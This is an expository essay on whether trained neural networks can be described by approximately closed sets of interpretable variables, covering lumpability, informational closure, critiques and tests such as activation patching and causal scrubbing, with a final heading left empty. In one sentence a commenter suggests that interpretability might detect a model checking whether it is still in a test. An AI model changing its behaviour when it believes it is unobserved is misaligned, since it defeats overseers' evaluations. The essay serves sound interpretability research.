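# Whether Trained Neural Networks Can Be Described by Approximately Closed Sets of Human-Interpretable Variables

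## What it means for a description to be closed

A litre of air at room temperature holds more than 10²² molecules, but engineers who work with air do not track them. If a piston halves the volume while the temperature stays the same, the pressure doubles, wherever the individual molecules are. Pressure, volume and temperature form a closed description, meaning a set of variables whose next values depend only on their present values and on outside input, such as the push on the piston. The molecules still cause these changes, but their individual positions make no further difference to the three quantities.

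The essay *Interpretability through two lenses* offers the gas as a model for studying large neural networks, which also have a huge number of small parts. A closed description of a trained network would be a short list of quantities, each of which a person can name, that together determine what the network computes next. Exact closure is probably too much to ask, and a more realistic hope is approximate closure, which means closure up to a stated error on a stated range of inputs.

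"Approximate closure" is not a standard term in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of trained networks, but the field has a related belief. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), many researchers informally assume that a network's internal values encode variables, that successive layers combine these variables in structured circuits, and that the circuits implement algorithms which people can to some degree understand. These assumptions could all hold even if the variables found so far left out half of what matters. Closure adds the claim that whatever the variables omit makes little difference. The closest existing term is probably "separation of scales", which *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) uses for a level of description at which one can ignore finer fluctuations. *Validating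 Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach, with axioms that require an interpretation to match the network approximately, both piece by piece and overall.

### What there is to describe

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function and outputs a new list for the next layer. Training sets the weights. The numbers the layers compute for a particular input are called activations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the program's memory, which reverse engineers have to divide into variables before they can understand any instruction.

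Large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one running vector, called the residual stream, for each token. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result to it, so later layers can use what earlier layers computed.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, often as a direction. For example, the further the activation vector extends along the direction for "this text is French", the more strongly the network represents that property. Olah admits that features are hard to define well. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". If only properties with a human name count, the definition excludes anything the network represents that people have no concept for. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautiously treats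 neurons as coordinates of the architecture and features as hypotheses about which variables the model uses.

Networks also seem to store more features than a layer has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and it works as long as few features are active at once. Because the directions overlap, other features interfere with a measurement along any one direction, so even a well-chosen variable has a small error that depends on features outside the description.

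### A chain of three states

The theory of Markov chains gives closure an exact meaning. A Markov chain is a random process in which the present state alone fixes the odds of the next one. Take a chain with three states and these chances of moving at each step:

| From | to a | to b | to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If we merge a and b into a single state M, we record only whether the chain is in M or in c. The chance of being in M at the next step is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 from a and 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 from b. The two states differ a good deal in how they move between each other, but the merged record doesn't show this. The merged process is itself a Markov chain, which moves from M to c with chance 0.2 and from c to M with chance 0.4.

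This works because a and b have the same total chance of moving into each merged state, a condition called strong lumpability. The merged process is a Markov chain from every starting distribution if and only if the grouping is strongly lumpable, a result that *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) presents as the Kemeny–Snell theorem.

If row b is changed to 0.1, 0.65, 0.25, the chance of moving to c is 0.20 from a and 0.25 from b. The difference of 0.05 is the closure error, which measures how much the omitted detail still affects the coarse variable's next step. *On the lumpability of tree-valued Markov chains* (2024) calls such a difference the lumping error, and calls a chain ε-lumpable if no such difference exceeds ε. The altered chain is therefore 0.05-lumpable.

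In the altered chain, the probability of leaving M now depends on how long the chain has been there. When the chain has just arrived from c, it is in a with probability 0.75, and its probability of leaving M is 0.2125. The longer it stays in M, the more likely it is to be in b, and the probability of leaving rises towards 0.236. An observer who sees only M and c could therefore predict exits better by remembering how long the chain has been in M, and this kind of dependence on history is a common sign of a missing variable.

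Suppose the observer ignores this and keeps the old exit chance of 0.2. The old rule predicts that the chain spends 33.3% of its time in c in the long run, but the true figure is 36.25%. The mistake persists but does not grow, because the effect of an old error is multiplied by 0.4 at every step. *Bounding the coarse graining error in hidden Markov dynamics* (2011) gives a general result of this type, in which the error over one step bounds the error at all later times.

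### Layers in the place of time

In a network, layers can stand in for time steps. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) takes this view when it follows a transformer's activations from layer to layer as a path through space. Write x for the activations at one layer, F for the map that the next layer applies, φ for the coarse map that turns activations into a few variables, and G for a rule on those variables alone. The description is closed when

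φ(F(x)) ≈ G(φ(x)).

The left side applies the real layer and then summarizes the result, while the right side summarizes the input and then applies the short rule. The closure error is the distance between the two results over the range of inputs the claim covers. In the chain example, φ merges a with b, and G is the two-state table. *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping* (2026) makes the same comparison in matrix form and chooses the coarse rule that minimizes the overall discrepancy.

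Networks differ from chains in a few ways. Each layer has its own weights, so φ and G may have to differ between layers. In a transformer, the residual streams of different tokens also exchange information, so a description of one token's stream must either include the others or treat them as outside input. A layer is also deterministic, so closure fails only when the layer maps two sets of activations with the same coarse values to different coarse values. Researchers can measure all of this because they can record and set a network's internal values exactly. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that nobody can do this with weather, brains or economies.

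Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, prove the corresponding condition for training, where the fine state is the set of weights and time is real time. Their smallest example has two weights, a and w, and an output u = aw that training pushes towards 2. The weights (1, 1) and (2, ½) both give an output of 1, but the output starts to rise at a rate of 2 from the first pair and 4.25 from the second, so the output alone is not closed. Adding the variable K = a² + w² closes the description. Physicists call such additions closure variables, and *Learning Permutation-invariant Macroscopic Dynamics* (2026) trains a neural network to find them for physical systems. In the two-weight example, the closed description needs both u and K, so it has as many variables as the original.

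Small errors can grow in such systems. Wang and colleagues show that the distance between a reduced description and its target is at most e^(LT)(δ + Tε), where δ is the initial error, ε is the error in the rule, T is the length of time and L measures how strongly the rule can amplify differences. The real error may be far smaller. Still, an error can grow at each layer of an eighty-layer network, so a good match across one layer is weak evidence about the whole network.

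### Closure in bits

Closure also has a version in terms of information, which does not require anyone to write down G. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, call a coarse process informationally closed when its own past predicts its future as well as the full fine-grained past does. With X for the fine process, Z for the coarse one and I for mutual information (the number of bits that one quantity gives about another), the condition is

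I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z).

Their everyday case is a computer running the command c = a + b. The result depends on the values of a and b, and the electrons in the transistors add nothing to the prediction. (They also define causal and computational forms of closure, and prove the causal form equivalent to this one.)

The difference between the two sides gives a closure error in bits. For the altered three-state chain in its long-run distribution, the coarse state gives about 0.100 bits of information about the next coarse state, and the fine state adds roughly 0.0016 bits. The merged description therefore misses less than 2% of the information available about the next coarse state. Because the closure error is an average, a detail that matters greatly on one input in a million would barely change it. For safety questions, the largest gap may be a better measure.

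Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, applies the idea to a Hopfield network, an early model of memory in which every neuron is either +1 or −1 and connects to all the others. A formula sets the weights so that chosen patterns become stable states. With these weights, each neuron's input depends only on the current state's overlaps with the stored patterns, which measure how closely the state resembles each one. The current overlaps are therefore enough to predict later ones, apart from a small error. This error arises because the overlaps include a connection from each neuron to itself, which the model leaves out, and it vanishes as the number of neurons grows relative to the number of patterns.

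Rosas built networks of 400 neurons, stored the letters G, J and R in all their rotations and reflections, and tried to predict coarse variables 250 steps ahead. Variables that followed the symmetries of the patterns, such as which letter is present regardless of its orientation, predicted their own future values substantially better than random groupings of the same size did. So a neural network can have closed variables with plain names. But here the designer stored the patterns by formula and knew the variables beforehand, an advantage nobody has with a network trained on text.

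### Why closure alone is cheap

Some descriptions are closed for uninteresting reasons. The full set of activations in a layer is closed because it determines the next layer's activations by construction. A constant is also closed, because if φ returns 7 for every input, the rule "stay at 7" never fails. Rosas and colleagues give pure noise as another example. The fine state doesn't help predict noise, so leaving it out makes the coarse description's predictions no worse.

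The variable "the answer that the remaining layers will produce from these activations" is harder to dismiss. Its value stays the same from layer to layer, so its update rule is to copy it. It is compact and captures the behaviour perfectly, but it is useless because the only general way to find its value is to run the network.

A useful description therefore has to meet other demands. It has to be small, partly because human memory is limited and partly because larger descriptions are harder to check. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) notes that verifying interpretability directly takes effort that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The description also has to be informative about behaviour, which excludes constants and noise. Finally, its variables have to be nameable, meaning that words convey what they are well enough for someone else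 to predict their values. This excludes the copied answer, at least on tasks where people could not work out the answer themselves.

These demands conflict. How far a network can be compressed depends heavily on how much of its behaviour the description has to cover, as an example from Wang and colleagues shows. They trained a network of 240 neurons and 720 weights on three inputs. Over a short stretch of training in which no neuron switched on or off at any of those inputs, fifteen averages over groups of neurons reproduced the network's outputs on them to within about 10⁻¹³. But for a broad class of such networks, any smooth and exact description of the output on every possible input needs at least two numbers per neuron, which here comes to 480, or two thirds of the number of weights.

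Dmitry Vaintrob has a standing objection to interpretability talks, which concerns how much a description must cover. In *Dmitry's Koan* he writes, "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." His example of a description that is too coarse is a table of which words tend to follow the previous two or three. The table accounts for most of the improvement in loss (the prediction error that training reduces) between an untrained transformer and a large Llama model, so by that measure it nearly explains Llama. Yet it predicts text worse than GPT-1, a small model from 2018, because most of what people mean by ability comes from the last small reduction in loss.

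At the other extreme, one could try to explain all the noise that training left behind. Vaintrob thinks even the middle course of explaining only what is useful to the network is too ambitious. A network with spare capacity can memorise single training examples, each of which lowers the training loss a little. Memorising trivia can lower even the loss on fresh text, as with a line of obscure fan fiction that its admirers have posted a few dozen times.

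His remedy is to attach a level of loss to each finding. Researchers pick a level, look for an earlier saved version of the same network that performs at that level, and run the experiment on it. A closure error needs the same treatment, because an error of 5% means little until one knows which abilities fall within that 5%.

### Keeping parts or merging detail

In *Subsets and quotients in interpretability*, Erik Jenner borrows two terms from mathematics for two ways to start looking for such a description. A subset explains some parts of the network fully and leaves out the rest, like a chapter reproduced word for word from a book. A quotient covers the whole network roughly by merging details, like a summary of the book, so the exact details can't be recovered from it.

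Jenner gives as an example of a subset a study that traces how the small language model GPT-2 picks the right name to complete a sentence. The study explains a few components closely, on one narrow kind of input. His example of a quotient is the familiar account of image networks, in which early layers detect edges and curves and later layers assemble them into objects. When he wrote, he judged that most interpretability research dealt with subsets, and he wanted more work on quotients, partly because each kind can help the other. A rough account of a network shows which parts are worth studying closely, and close study of a few parts can test that account. One reader objected that a high-level model, like any other theory, also holds only on some inputs. That seems right, so a claim of approximate closure has to state which inputs it covers, for quotients as much as for subsets.

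Both strategies are ways of choosing φ. Finding simple parts first means φ keeps some components or features and drops the others, and the closure error is whatever the dropped ones still contribute. This may be large in a transformer, because every component adds to the same residual stream. Finding coarse variables first means φ merges many activations into a few quantities, and the error comes from differences that the merging hides. The typical failures also differ. A search for parts can produce hundreds of features with good names that together don't determine what happens next, while a search for coarse variables can produce a small set whose current values predict its later ones well but which nobody can put into words.

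## Whether complexity rules out a closed description

Both search strategies can succeed only if there is a φ worth finding. Critics of mechanistic interpretability doubt that there is, mainly because the networks are so large and their parts so interconnected. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that complex systems "cannot easily be reduced to simple mechanisms". Such systems have huge numbers of components joined by weak, nonlinear connections, and the whole has properties that no small group of components has. Meteorologists don't forecast by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. On this view, a large network is a complex system like the weather or a brain, and looking for simple mechanisms in it is a mistake.

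Their stronger argument is about compression. An explanation has to be short enough for a person to hold in mind, but the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes. If a paragraph could capture what those weights do, a far smaller model should be able to do the same job equally well. A summary also loses the rare cases first. Much of a model's size is used to handle cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and those are often the cases where the risks arise.

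They also cite past disappointments, including recent ones with sparse autoencoders (a method for extracting features). Two of the older cases look like failures of closure on a range of inputs. In 2021, researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT and saw a clear pattern, which vanished when they switched to another dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task. Those components accounted for less of the model's performance when the task's format changed slightly.

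The comparison with weather gives only limited support to the claim that complexity rules out a closed description. Forecasters can ignore molecules because pressure, temperature, humidity and wind come close to determining their own next values. The AI Frontiers essay recommends starting from patterns across many neurons, on the grounds that a higher-level analysis is often enough to predict what a complex system does. This is an argument against looking for simple parts first, and it works only if good coarse variables exist.

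The compression argument has a partial answer too, because the terabytes may be needed for φ and not for G. The essay quotes a 2018 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. Finding the pedestrian in the pixels does take a large network. But once "pedestrian ahead" has a value, the rule for what to do about it can be short. (This defence has a limit, since moving all of the work into φ leads back to the useless variable that simply copies the network's final answer.)

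The point about rare cases still holds despite both replies, and it is another reason to judge a description by its largest closure error as well as its average one.

### Systems that one can only run

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay from November 2022, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It borrows the idea of computational irreducibility from ecology. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can predict its future state without computing the steps in between. The solar system is reducible, because astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be millions of years from now, but ecologists have no such shortcut for predicting what an invasive species will do. Even simple deterministic rules with exactly known starting conditions can produce behaviour that nobody can predict without running the rules.

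The essay lists three causes of irreducibility in ecosystems: it is hard to know beforehand which features of an environment will matter, the communities are complex, and organisms create new niches as they go. Its author expects all three in advanced AI systems acting in the world, and concludes that the most efficient way to predict such an agent is generally to run it in the exact environment in question. The author considers the Human Brain Project a failure and offers it as a warning. That project set out to simulate the brain from individual neurons upward, with an announced budget of $1.6 billion.

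A commenter named Erik replied with the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. It searches through possible continuations and gives high values to positions where it is clearly winning. Someone who knew only this much could predict that it will win at chess, though nobody can predict its moves without running it. Erik thought interpretability might find similar facts about other systems, for instance that a model is checking whether it is still in a test environment. The essay's author agreed that some coarse predictions are possible but thought extracting them quickly would take a lot of luck.

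Fluids are another example, which *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* uses for a related purpose. The path of a turbulent fluid is extremely hard to calculate, but the Reynolds number, computed from the pipe's width and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity, predicts whether the flow will be turbulent.

These examples show that coarse predictions are possible even when a system is irreducible, but a coarse prediction is less than a closed description. "It will win" predicts how the game ends without predicting the next value of any variable along the way.

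A better reply is that irreducibility and closure concern different things. A system is irreducible if one can't find its future state without going through every step. A description is closed if one can compute each step from its variables alone, without the detail it leaves out. If the only way to learn a program's output is to run it, the program is irreducible, but one can still compute each step from its variables without tracking the electrons in the chip, just as with the command c = a + b. A closed description can therefore be irreducible itself. Irreducibility rules out any shortcut to the complete future state, but it still allows a much smaller set of variables that one has to step through in order, and quick answers to some coarse questions. So a closed description of a network wouldn't guarantee that anyone could predict its behavior far ahead.

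Much of the irreducibility argument is also about the loop between an agent and its surroundings. Another commenter defended the essay by arguing that lethal outcomes could come from that loop, which would make them impossible to identify from the network's internals. This limits how useful a closed description would be, but it doesn't rule one out, because the definition of closure treats the surroundings as outside input.

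It is also unclear how irreducible trained networks are. The essay claims only that future systems will "plausibly" be irreducible. One reader objected that the concept treats a matter of degree as a yes-or-no property. Coarse models in chemistry often hold up well in new conditions, while those in ecology often don't, and this reader saw reasons to expect networks to resemble either.

### Levels that run by themselves

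If irreducibility doesn't settle whether a closed description is possible, we need to know what makes a coarse level of a system self-contained. Rosas and colleagues define this by grouping together histories that lead to the same predictions about the system's future.

Two past histories of the coarse process belong to the same group if they give the same odds for everything the process might do later. These groups, with the odds of moving between them, make up the ε-machine of the process, which is the smallest model that predicts it as well as its own past allows. Grouping the histories of the fine process by what they predict about the coarse one gives the υ-machine (upsilon-machine), which contains every fine-grained distinction that matters to the coarse future. The coarse process is causally closed when the two machines match, group for group. Controlling finer details then gives no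 more power to steer the coarse variables than setting those variables directly.

Informational closure, the condition in bits, is equivalent to the other condition, although it looks weaker because it compares only amounts of information. The υ-machine keeps all the information in the fine past about the coarse future, using as few groups as possible. If the coarse past contains just as much of this information, then the ε-machine's groups predict the coarse future equally well, so each of them must fall inside a single υ-machine group. Two ε-machine groups can't fall inside the same υ-machine group, because they would then make identical predictions and the ε-machine would already have merged them.

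Computational closure compares theories of the two levels. It holds when one can get the coarse process's ε-machine by merging states of the fine process's own ε-machine, so that simplifying the detailed theory yields the correct coarse theory. For coarse variables computed from the present state alone, causal closure implies computational closure. The converse fails, and the counterexample is instructive:

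| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If states 1 and 2 are merged into A, states 3 and 4 are merged into B, and the chain starts in a random state, the record of As and Bs looks exactly like tosses of a fair coin. The best theory of a fair coin has a single state, which we can get by merging all the states of any machine, so computational closure holds. But someone who sees the fine state knows the next letter for certain, since 1 and 3 always lead to A while 2 and 4 always lead to B. The closure error is one bit, the largest possible for a variable with two values, and it cannot be detected from the coarse variables alone.

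These theorems don't apply directly to a pass through a network's layers. They assume discrete states and statistics that stay the same over time, whereas activations are practically continuous and every layer has its own weights. The authors also say that the machines are hard to estimate for large systems. Their worked examples are still useful because they show which properties of a system allow a description to omit detail.

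### What lets detail drop out

Most ways of grouping the states of a Markov chain destroy the Markov property, so when a grouping preserves it, there is usually a reason. For a gas, the reason is that averages over many similar parts hardly depend on which part is in which state. Rosas and colleagues use the Ehrenfest model, in which molecules sit in two connected chambers. At each step, the model picks one molecule at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. With 40 molecules, 30 of them on the left, and q = ½, the left chamber loses a molecule with probability ½ × 30/40 = 0.375 and gains one with probability ½ × 10/40 = 0.125. These probabilities depend only on how many molecules are on the left, not on which ones, so the count on the left is exactly closed. Its 41 possible values replace about a trillion arrangements.

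Now suppose that one molecule is stuck to the wall and never moves. If it is on the left, the chance of losing a molecule falls to 0.3625, so the count is no longer quite closed. The error is 0.0125, which is q divided by the number of molecules, so one stuck molecule matters less when there are more molecules.

This may not help much with networks, because training makes neurons different from one another. Beren, another commenter on *The limited upside of interpretability*, hoped for a theory of neural networks in the style of statistical mechanics. The author replied that such a theory would have to deal with systems that have a small to moderate number of parts, where, as in most ecosystems, local interactions matter too much for averages to describe the system.

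Symmetry can close a description even when there are few parts. In a model magnet where every spin interacts equally with every other, the current energy determines the probability of each possible next energy, regardless of which spins point up. Training has symmetries of this kind. In a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then another, doubling the first and halving the second leaves the output unchanged. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, such symmetries produce quantities that stay constant during idealized training with infinitely small steps.

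A constant like this simplifies the two-weight example from the previous section. The output u = aw was not closed until K = a² + w² was added. But the difference D = a² − w² never changes in that example, and K = √(D² + 4u²), so once D is known, u is the only variable that changes. For the starting weights (2, ½), D is 3.75 and u is 1, which gives K = 4.25 as before. Real training takes finite, noisy steps, which slowly change D.

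Separation of scales works because fast details settle before the slow variables change much. For example, suppose a walker in a room with two corners leaves the room with probability 0.001 per step from one corner and 0.003 from the other. These rates differ by a factor of three, so the description "in the room" is far from closed. But if the walker also changes corners with probability 0.25 at every step, the effect of the starting corner halves with each step. The starting corner then changes the chance of having left by any later time by at most about 0.4 percentage points, so a single exit rate of 0.002 is good enough for most purposes. This mechanism seems more promising for training, which takes many small steps, than for a pass through a few dozen layers that each run once.

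Modularity limits which details can affect which variables. Another example from Rosas and colleagues is a random walk over a network of communities, with strong links inside each community and weak links between them. Say there are two communities of ten nodes and three of twenty, and links inside communities are a hundred times stronger than links between them. A walker in one of the small communities has about a 7% chance of leaving it at each step, whichever of the ten nodes it is on. The community is therefore a closed variable. The size of the community is a coarser variable that is also closed, and the system has at least three nested levels, each independent of the levels below.

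The closed levels of a system form a lattice, an ordering that runs from the full fine state to a constant, in which any two levels have a nearest common level above them and another below. The closed levels are a small part of all possible levels, which number 52 for a system with five states and 115,975 for one with ten. Rosas and colleagues simplify the lattice by replacing each level with its ε-machine, so that pure noise counts as equivalent to a constant and two exact copies of one process count once. They propose the simplified lattice as the blueprint of what a system computes at each level.

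A level can belong to the lattice and still carry very little information. One example is a ring of 40 cells, each 0 or 1, where a cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of 1s occur among itself and its two neighbours. Every cell contributes to three of the new values, so whether the total number of 1s is odd or even never changes. This parity is a closed and interpretable variable, but it captures only one bit of the 40. So it may be wrong to ask for *the* closed description of a network, since there could be several, and the coarsest may answer few of the questions people have.

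Researchers don't yet know whether trained networks are modular enough for this to help. Beren suggested that an advanced system might have a separate planner, value function and world model, in which case researchers could study the planner and ignore details such as how the system represents chairs. The essay's author replied that designing a network this way makes it more predictable but probably also less capable. In a transformer, the shared residual stream makes it harder to find clean boundaries between modules.

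### Errors that grow and errors that shrink

Approximate closure also depends on what happens to an error after it has occurred. Let e be the distance between the coarse values that a description predicts at one layer and the true ones. At the next layer the rule G makes a new error of at most ε, and it passes on the old error stretched by a factor of at most s. The new distance is therefore at most s·e + ε. Starting from a perfect match, the bound after n layers is

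ε(1 + s + s² + … + sⁿ⁻¹) = ε(sⁿ − 1)/(s − 1),

or simply nε when s = 1. With ε = 0.01 this gives:

| Stretch per layer (s) | Bound after 12 layers | Bound after 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | about 108,000 |

For a variable that ranges from 0 to 1, an error bound of 0.05 is useful, 0.40 is barely useful, and 108,000 is useless. The same error at each layer can therefore be harmless or serious, depending on s. These bounds are upper limits, and actual errors may partly cancel.

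The factor s describes the short rule G, not the network's full map F. A network could greatly amplify tiny differences in its activations with little effect on the coarse variables, as long as φ discards the amplified differences. This is another reason why unpredictable detail doesn't settle whether a closed description exists.

However, if G shrinks every difference to 0.8 of its size at each layer, then after 12 layers a real difference between two inputs also shrinks to about 7% of its original size. The description would then lose information about its input. A good rule has to remove small errors while keeping the differences that carry meaning. Digital circuits do this by pushing every voltage back towards a clear 0 or 1, which is a large part of why software is nearly independent of its hardware. A network could do something similar if its coarse variables took a few well-separated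 values and later layers corrected small deviations. The AI Frontiers essay mentions that models often keep much of their overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. This would fit with shrinking errors, but it could also mean that the removed layers did little on the inputs in question.

### Whether the variables would have names

A network could meet every condition so far even if nobody could understand its closed variables. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat this as the central risk for the field. They compare the concepts a machine uses with those people understand. People could learn some of the machine's unfamiliar concepts with effort and good explanations. Others might be alien concepts, which affect what the machine does but which nobody can translate into human terms.

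Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that alien concepts don't matter much, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that has implicit explanatory knowledge and belongs to some "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand most of it. The principle is modelled on the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Perhaps any mind above some threshold can likewise understand any other of its class, given time, memory aids and good explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the principle is true. They also leave it to others to define the complexity class, and nobody can test the strong form without that definition.

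The difference between "everything" and "most" matters for closure. Suppose people can name 90% of the variables in a closed description. The other 10% still affect the rest, so dropping them because they have no names introduces closure error. The weak principle could therefore be true of a network that has no closed description in nameable variables.

Human beings are the only other case for comparison, and the evidence from them is mixed. The AI Frontiers essay gives the example of a driver who can't explain choosing one parking spot over another, because countless factors they never noticed went into the choice. But a commenter, Beth, objected to *The limited upside of interpretability* that one can predict a good deal about people from their goals, habits and knowledge. These variables are coarse and have ordinary names, yet they work for a system at least as complex as a language model.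 They are far from closed, though, and people learned them by living among other people, not by measuring neurons.

Networks also provide some indirect evidence. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* reviews findings that networks with different designs and training data often develop similar internal representations. The representations in language models even become more like those in vision models as the language models get better at predicting text. If the similarity comes from structure in the data, a network's variables may track things in the world that people already have words for. Physicists take such universality as a sign that most details stop mattering at larger scales, an idea they make precise with renormalisation. But the amount of convergence researchers find depends on how they measure similarity, and networks could converge on concepts that people lack.

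The same paper lists four working assumptions behind mechanistic interpretability: linear representability, locality, sparsity and compositionality. Each would help with a different part of a closed description, but none amounts to closure.

Linear representability means that a variable corresponds to a direction in the activations, so its value can be read with a weighted sum. This keeps φ simple and prevents it from hiding the whole computation. But the variable's next value may still depend on quantities outside the description.

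Locality, if it means that each computation involves only a small part of the network, is more directly relevant to closure. Few things would influence each variable, and the rest of the network could do little to disturb it. Sparsity, the assumption that only a few features are active on any one input, reduces the interference that superposition causes and shortens the description of a single case, although the full list of features may still be enormous.

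Compositionality means that a network builds complicated variables from simpler ones in regular ways. It would supply the rule G. It would also help with naming the variables, because someone who understands the parts and how they combine can often work out the whole. It comes closest to closure, but only if the description includes all the parts that matter.

Small omissions can add up even when all four assumptions roughly hold. Suppose a description leaves out 1,000 features, each of which shifts the same variable by 0.001. If the shifts are independent and as likely to go up as down, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is about 0.03. If they are all in the same direction, the total is 1.

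## How a proposed description is tested on a network

Nobody can tell beforehand whether small omissions will cancel or add up, so researchers have to test a proposed description on the network itself. If the description is right about a variable, directly changing that variable inside the network should have all the downstream effects the description predicts.

Many tests of this kind are based on causal abstraction, a theory set out in detail in the 2025 journal version of *Causal Abstraction*. The theory compares a low-level model with a high-level one. The low-level model is the network, whose variables are its activations. The high-level model is the proposed description, which has a few named variables and a rule for computing each one from those before it. An alignment gives each named variable its own group of activations and a map from that group's values to the variable's value.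 The description ignores activations outside these groups. Together, the maps form the coarse map φ.

Now suppose someone changes something inside the network and makes the corresponding change in the description. The description is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every change that has a counterpart in the description,

φ(the network after the change) = the description after the corresponding change.

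The left side intervenes first and then abstracts, while the right side abstracts first and then intervenes.

Every alignment combines three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of one variable. Ignoring variables gives what Jenner calls a subset, and merging gives a quotient, so the same test works for both ways of searching for a description.

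### Swapping one internal value

Suppose someone proposes that a network trained to add three numbers, a, b and c, first computes a + b and then adds c. The proposal must specify which activations carry a + b. To test it, researchers run the network on a source input and record those activations. They then run it on a base input, replace the same activations with the recorded ones, and let the later layers finish the calculation. This is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching.

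| Run | a | b | c | a + b | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Source | 6 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Base, with a + b from the source | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 12 |

The description predicts 9 + 3 = 12, which isn't the right answer for either input. If the network still outputs 6, the later layers don't use those activations, even if one can read a + b from them perfectly. An output of 14 would suggest that the activations also carry c.

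Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the description give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the score only measures agreement on ordinary inputs.

On small tasks, one can try every swap. *Causal Abstraction* includes a hand-built network that computes whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The description has two intermediate variables, one for each pair, which record whether the shapes in that pair match. With three shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each variable. The description agrees with the network in every case.

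In a trained network, a variable may be spread over many neurons. A method called distributed alignment search therefore rotates the activation space before each swap, so that a variable can occupy a direction that doesn't line up with any neuron. It uses gradient descent to find the rotation that makes as many swaps as possible come out as the description predicts. Researchers used this method to find the same two variables in a network trained on the shapes task, although the variables weren't apparent from its weights.

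### Why correct predictions are not enough

Another small network in *Causal Abstraction* returns the larger of two positive numbers, x and y. Its three hidden units hold x − y, y − x and x + y, with any negative value replaced by 0, and the output is half their total. For x = 5 and y = 3, the units hold 2, 0 and 8, so the output is 5. The paper reduces the hidden units to one yes-or-no variable that records whether x is at least as large as y. The rule is then to output x for yes and y for no, which is correct for every input.

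However, the rule fails an interchange intervention. With x = 1 and y = 4 as the source, the units hold 0, 3 and 5, and the answer is no. If we copy the first two units into the run on 5 and 3, the units hold 0, 3 and 8, and the network outputs 5.5, but the rule predicts 3. The rule fails because the two copied units also hold the distance between x and y, and the output depends on these units only through that distance. If we replace the yes-or-no variable with the distance, the description predicts half of 5 + 3 + 3, which is 5.5.

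Closure under intervention is a stronger demand than closure on ordinary inputs. Ordinary inputs produce only certain combinations of values, such as 5, 3 and yes, and within those combinations one variable can stand in for another undetected. A swap can reveal this by creating combinations that ordinary inputs don't produce. Asiaee (2026) notes in *Efficient Discovery of Approximate Causal Abstractions via Neural Mechanism Sparsification* that networks can do well on ordinary measures of behaviour and still fail intervention tests.

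Interchange accuracy is a weaker requirement than closure in one respect, because it compares only final outputs. A description with several steps is closed only if each intermediate variable also takes the value the description predicts for it.

### Scrambling what the description leaves out

An interchange intervention changes a variable and leaves the rest of the base run unchanged. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead keeps the variables at their values and replaces everything that should be irrelevant under the description with activations from randomly chosen inputs.

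Suppose the input to the adding network is again (1, 2, 3). The activations for a + b now come from a random input where a + b is also 3, such as (0, 3, 8), and the activations for c come from one where c is 3, such as (7, 5, 3). All other activations come from arbitrary inputs. If the description is right, the network still outputs 6. The procedure works backwards from the output and treats every connection this way, so a single run can mix activations from many inputs. The score is the proportion of the network's original performance that remains, measured, for example, by its loss.

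Scrubbing comes close to measuring the closure error directly, because it shows how much the omitted details still affect the output. It also reveals the problem with the yes-or-no variable. For the input 5 and 3, scrubbing might take the values of the first two hidden units from the input 9 and 1, for which the answer is also yes. The hidden units then hold 8, 0 and 8, and the network outputs 8 instead of the correct answer, 5.

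But scrubbing never changes the value of a variable in the description, so it can't confirm that changing a variable has the predicted effect. A description can also pass trivially by treating every activation as a relevant variable, because then there is nothing left to scramble and the network keeps all of its performance. Closure has the same problem, because the full set of activations is closed by construction.

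### Scoring a partial match

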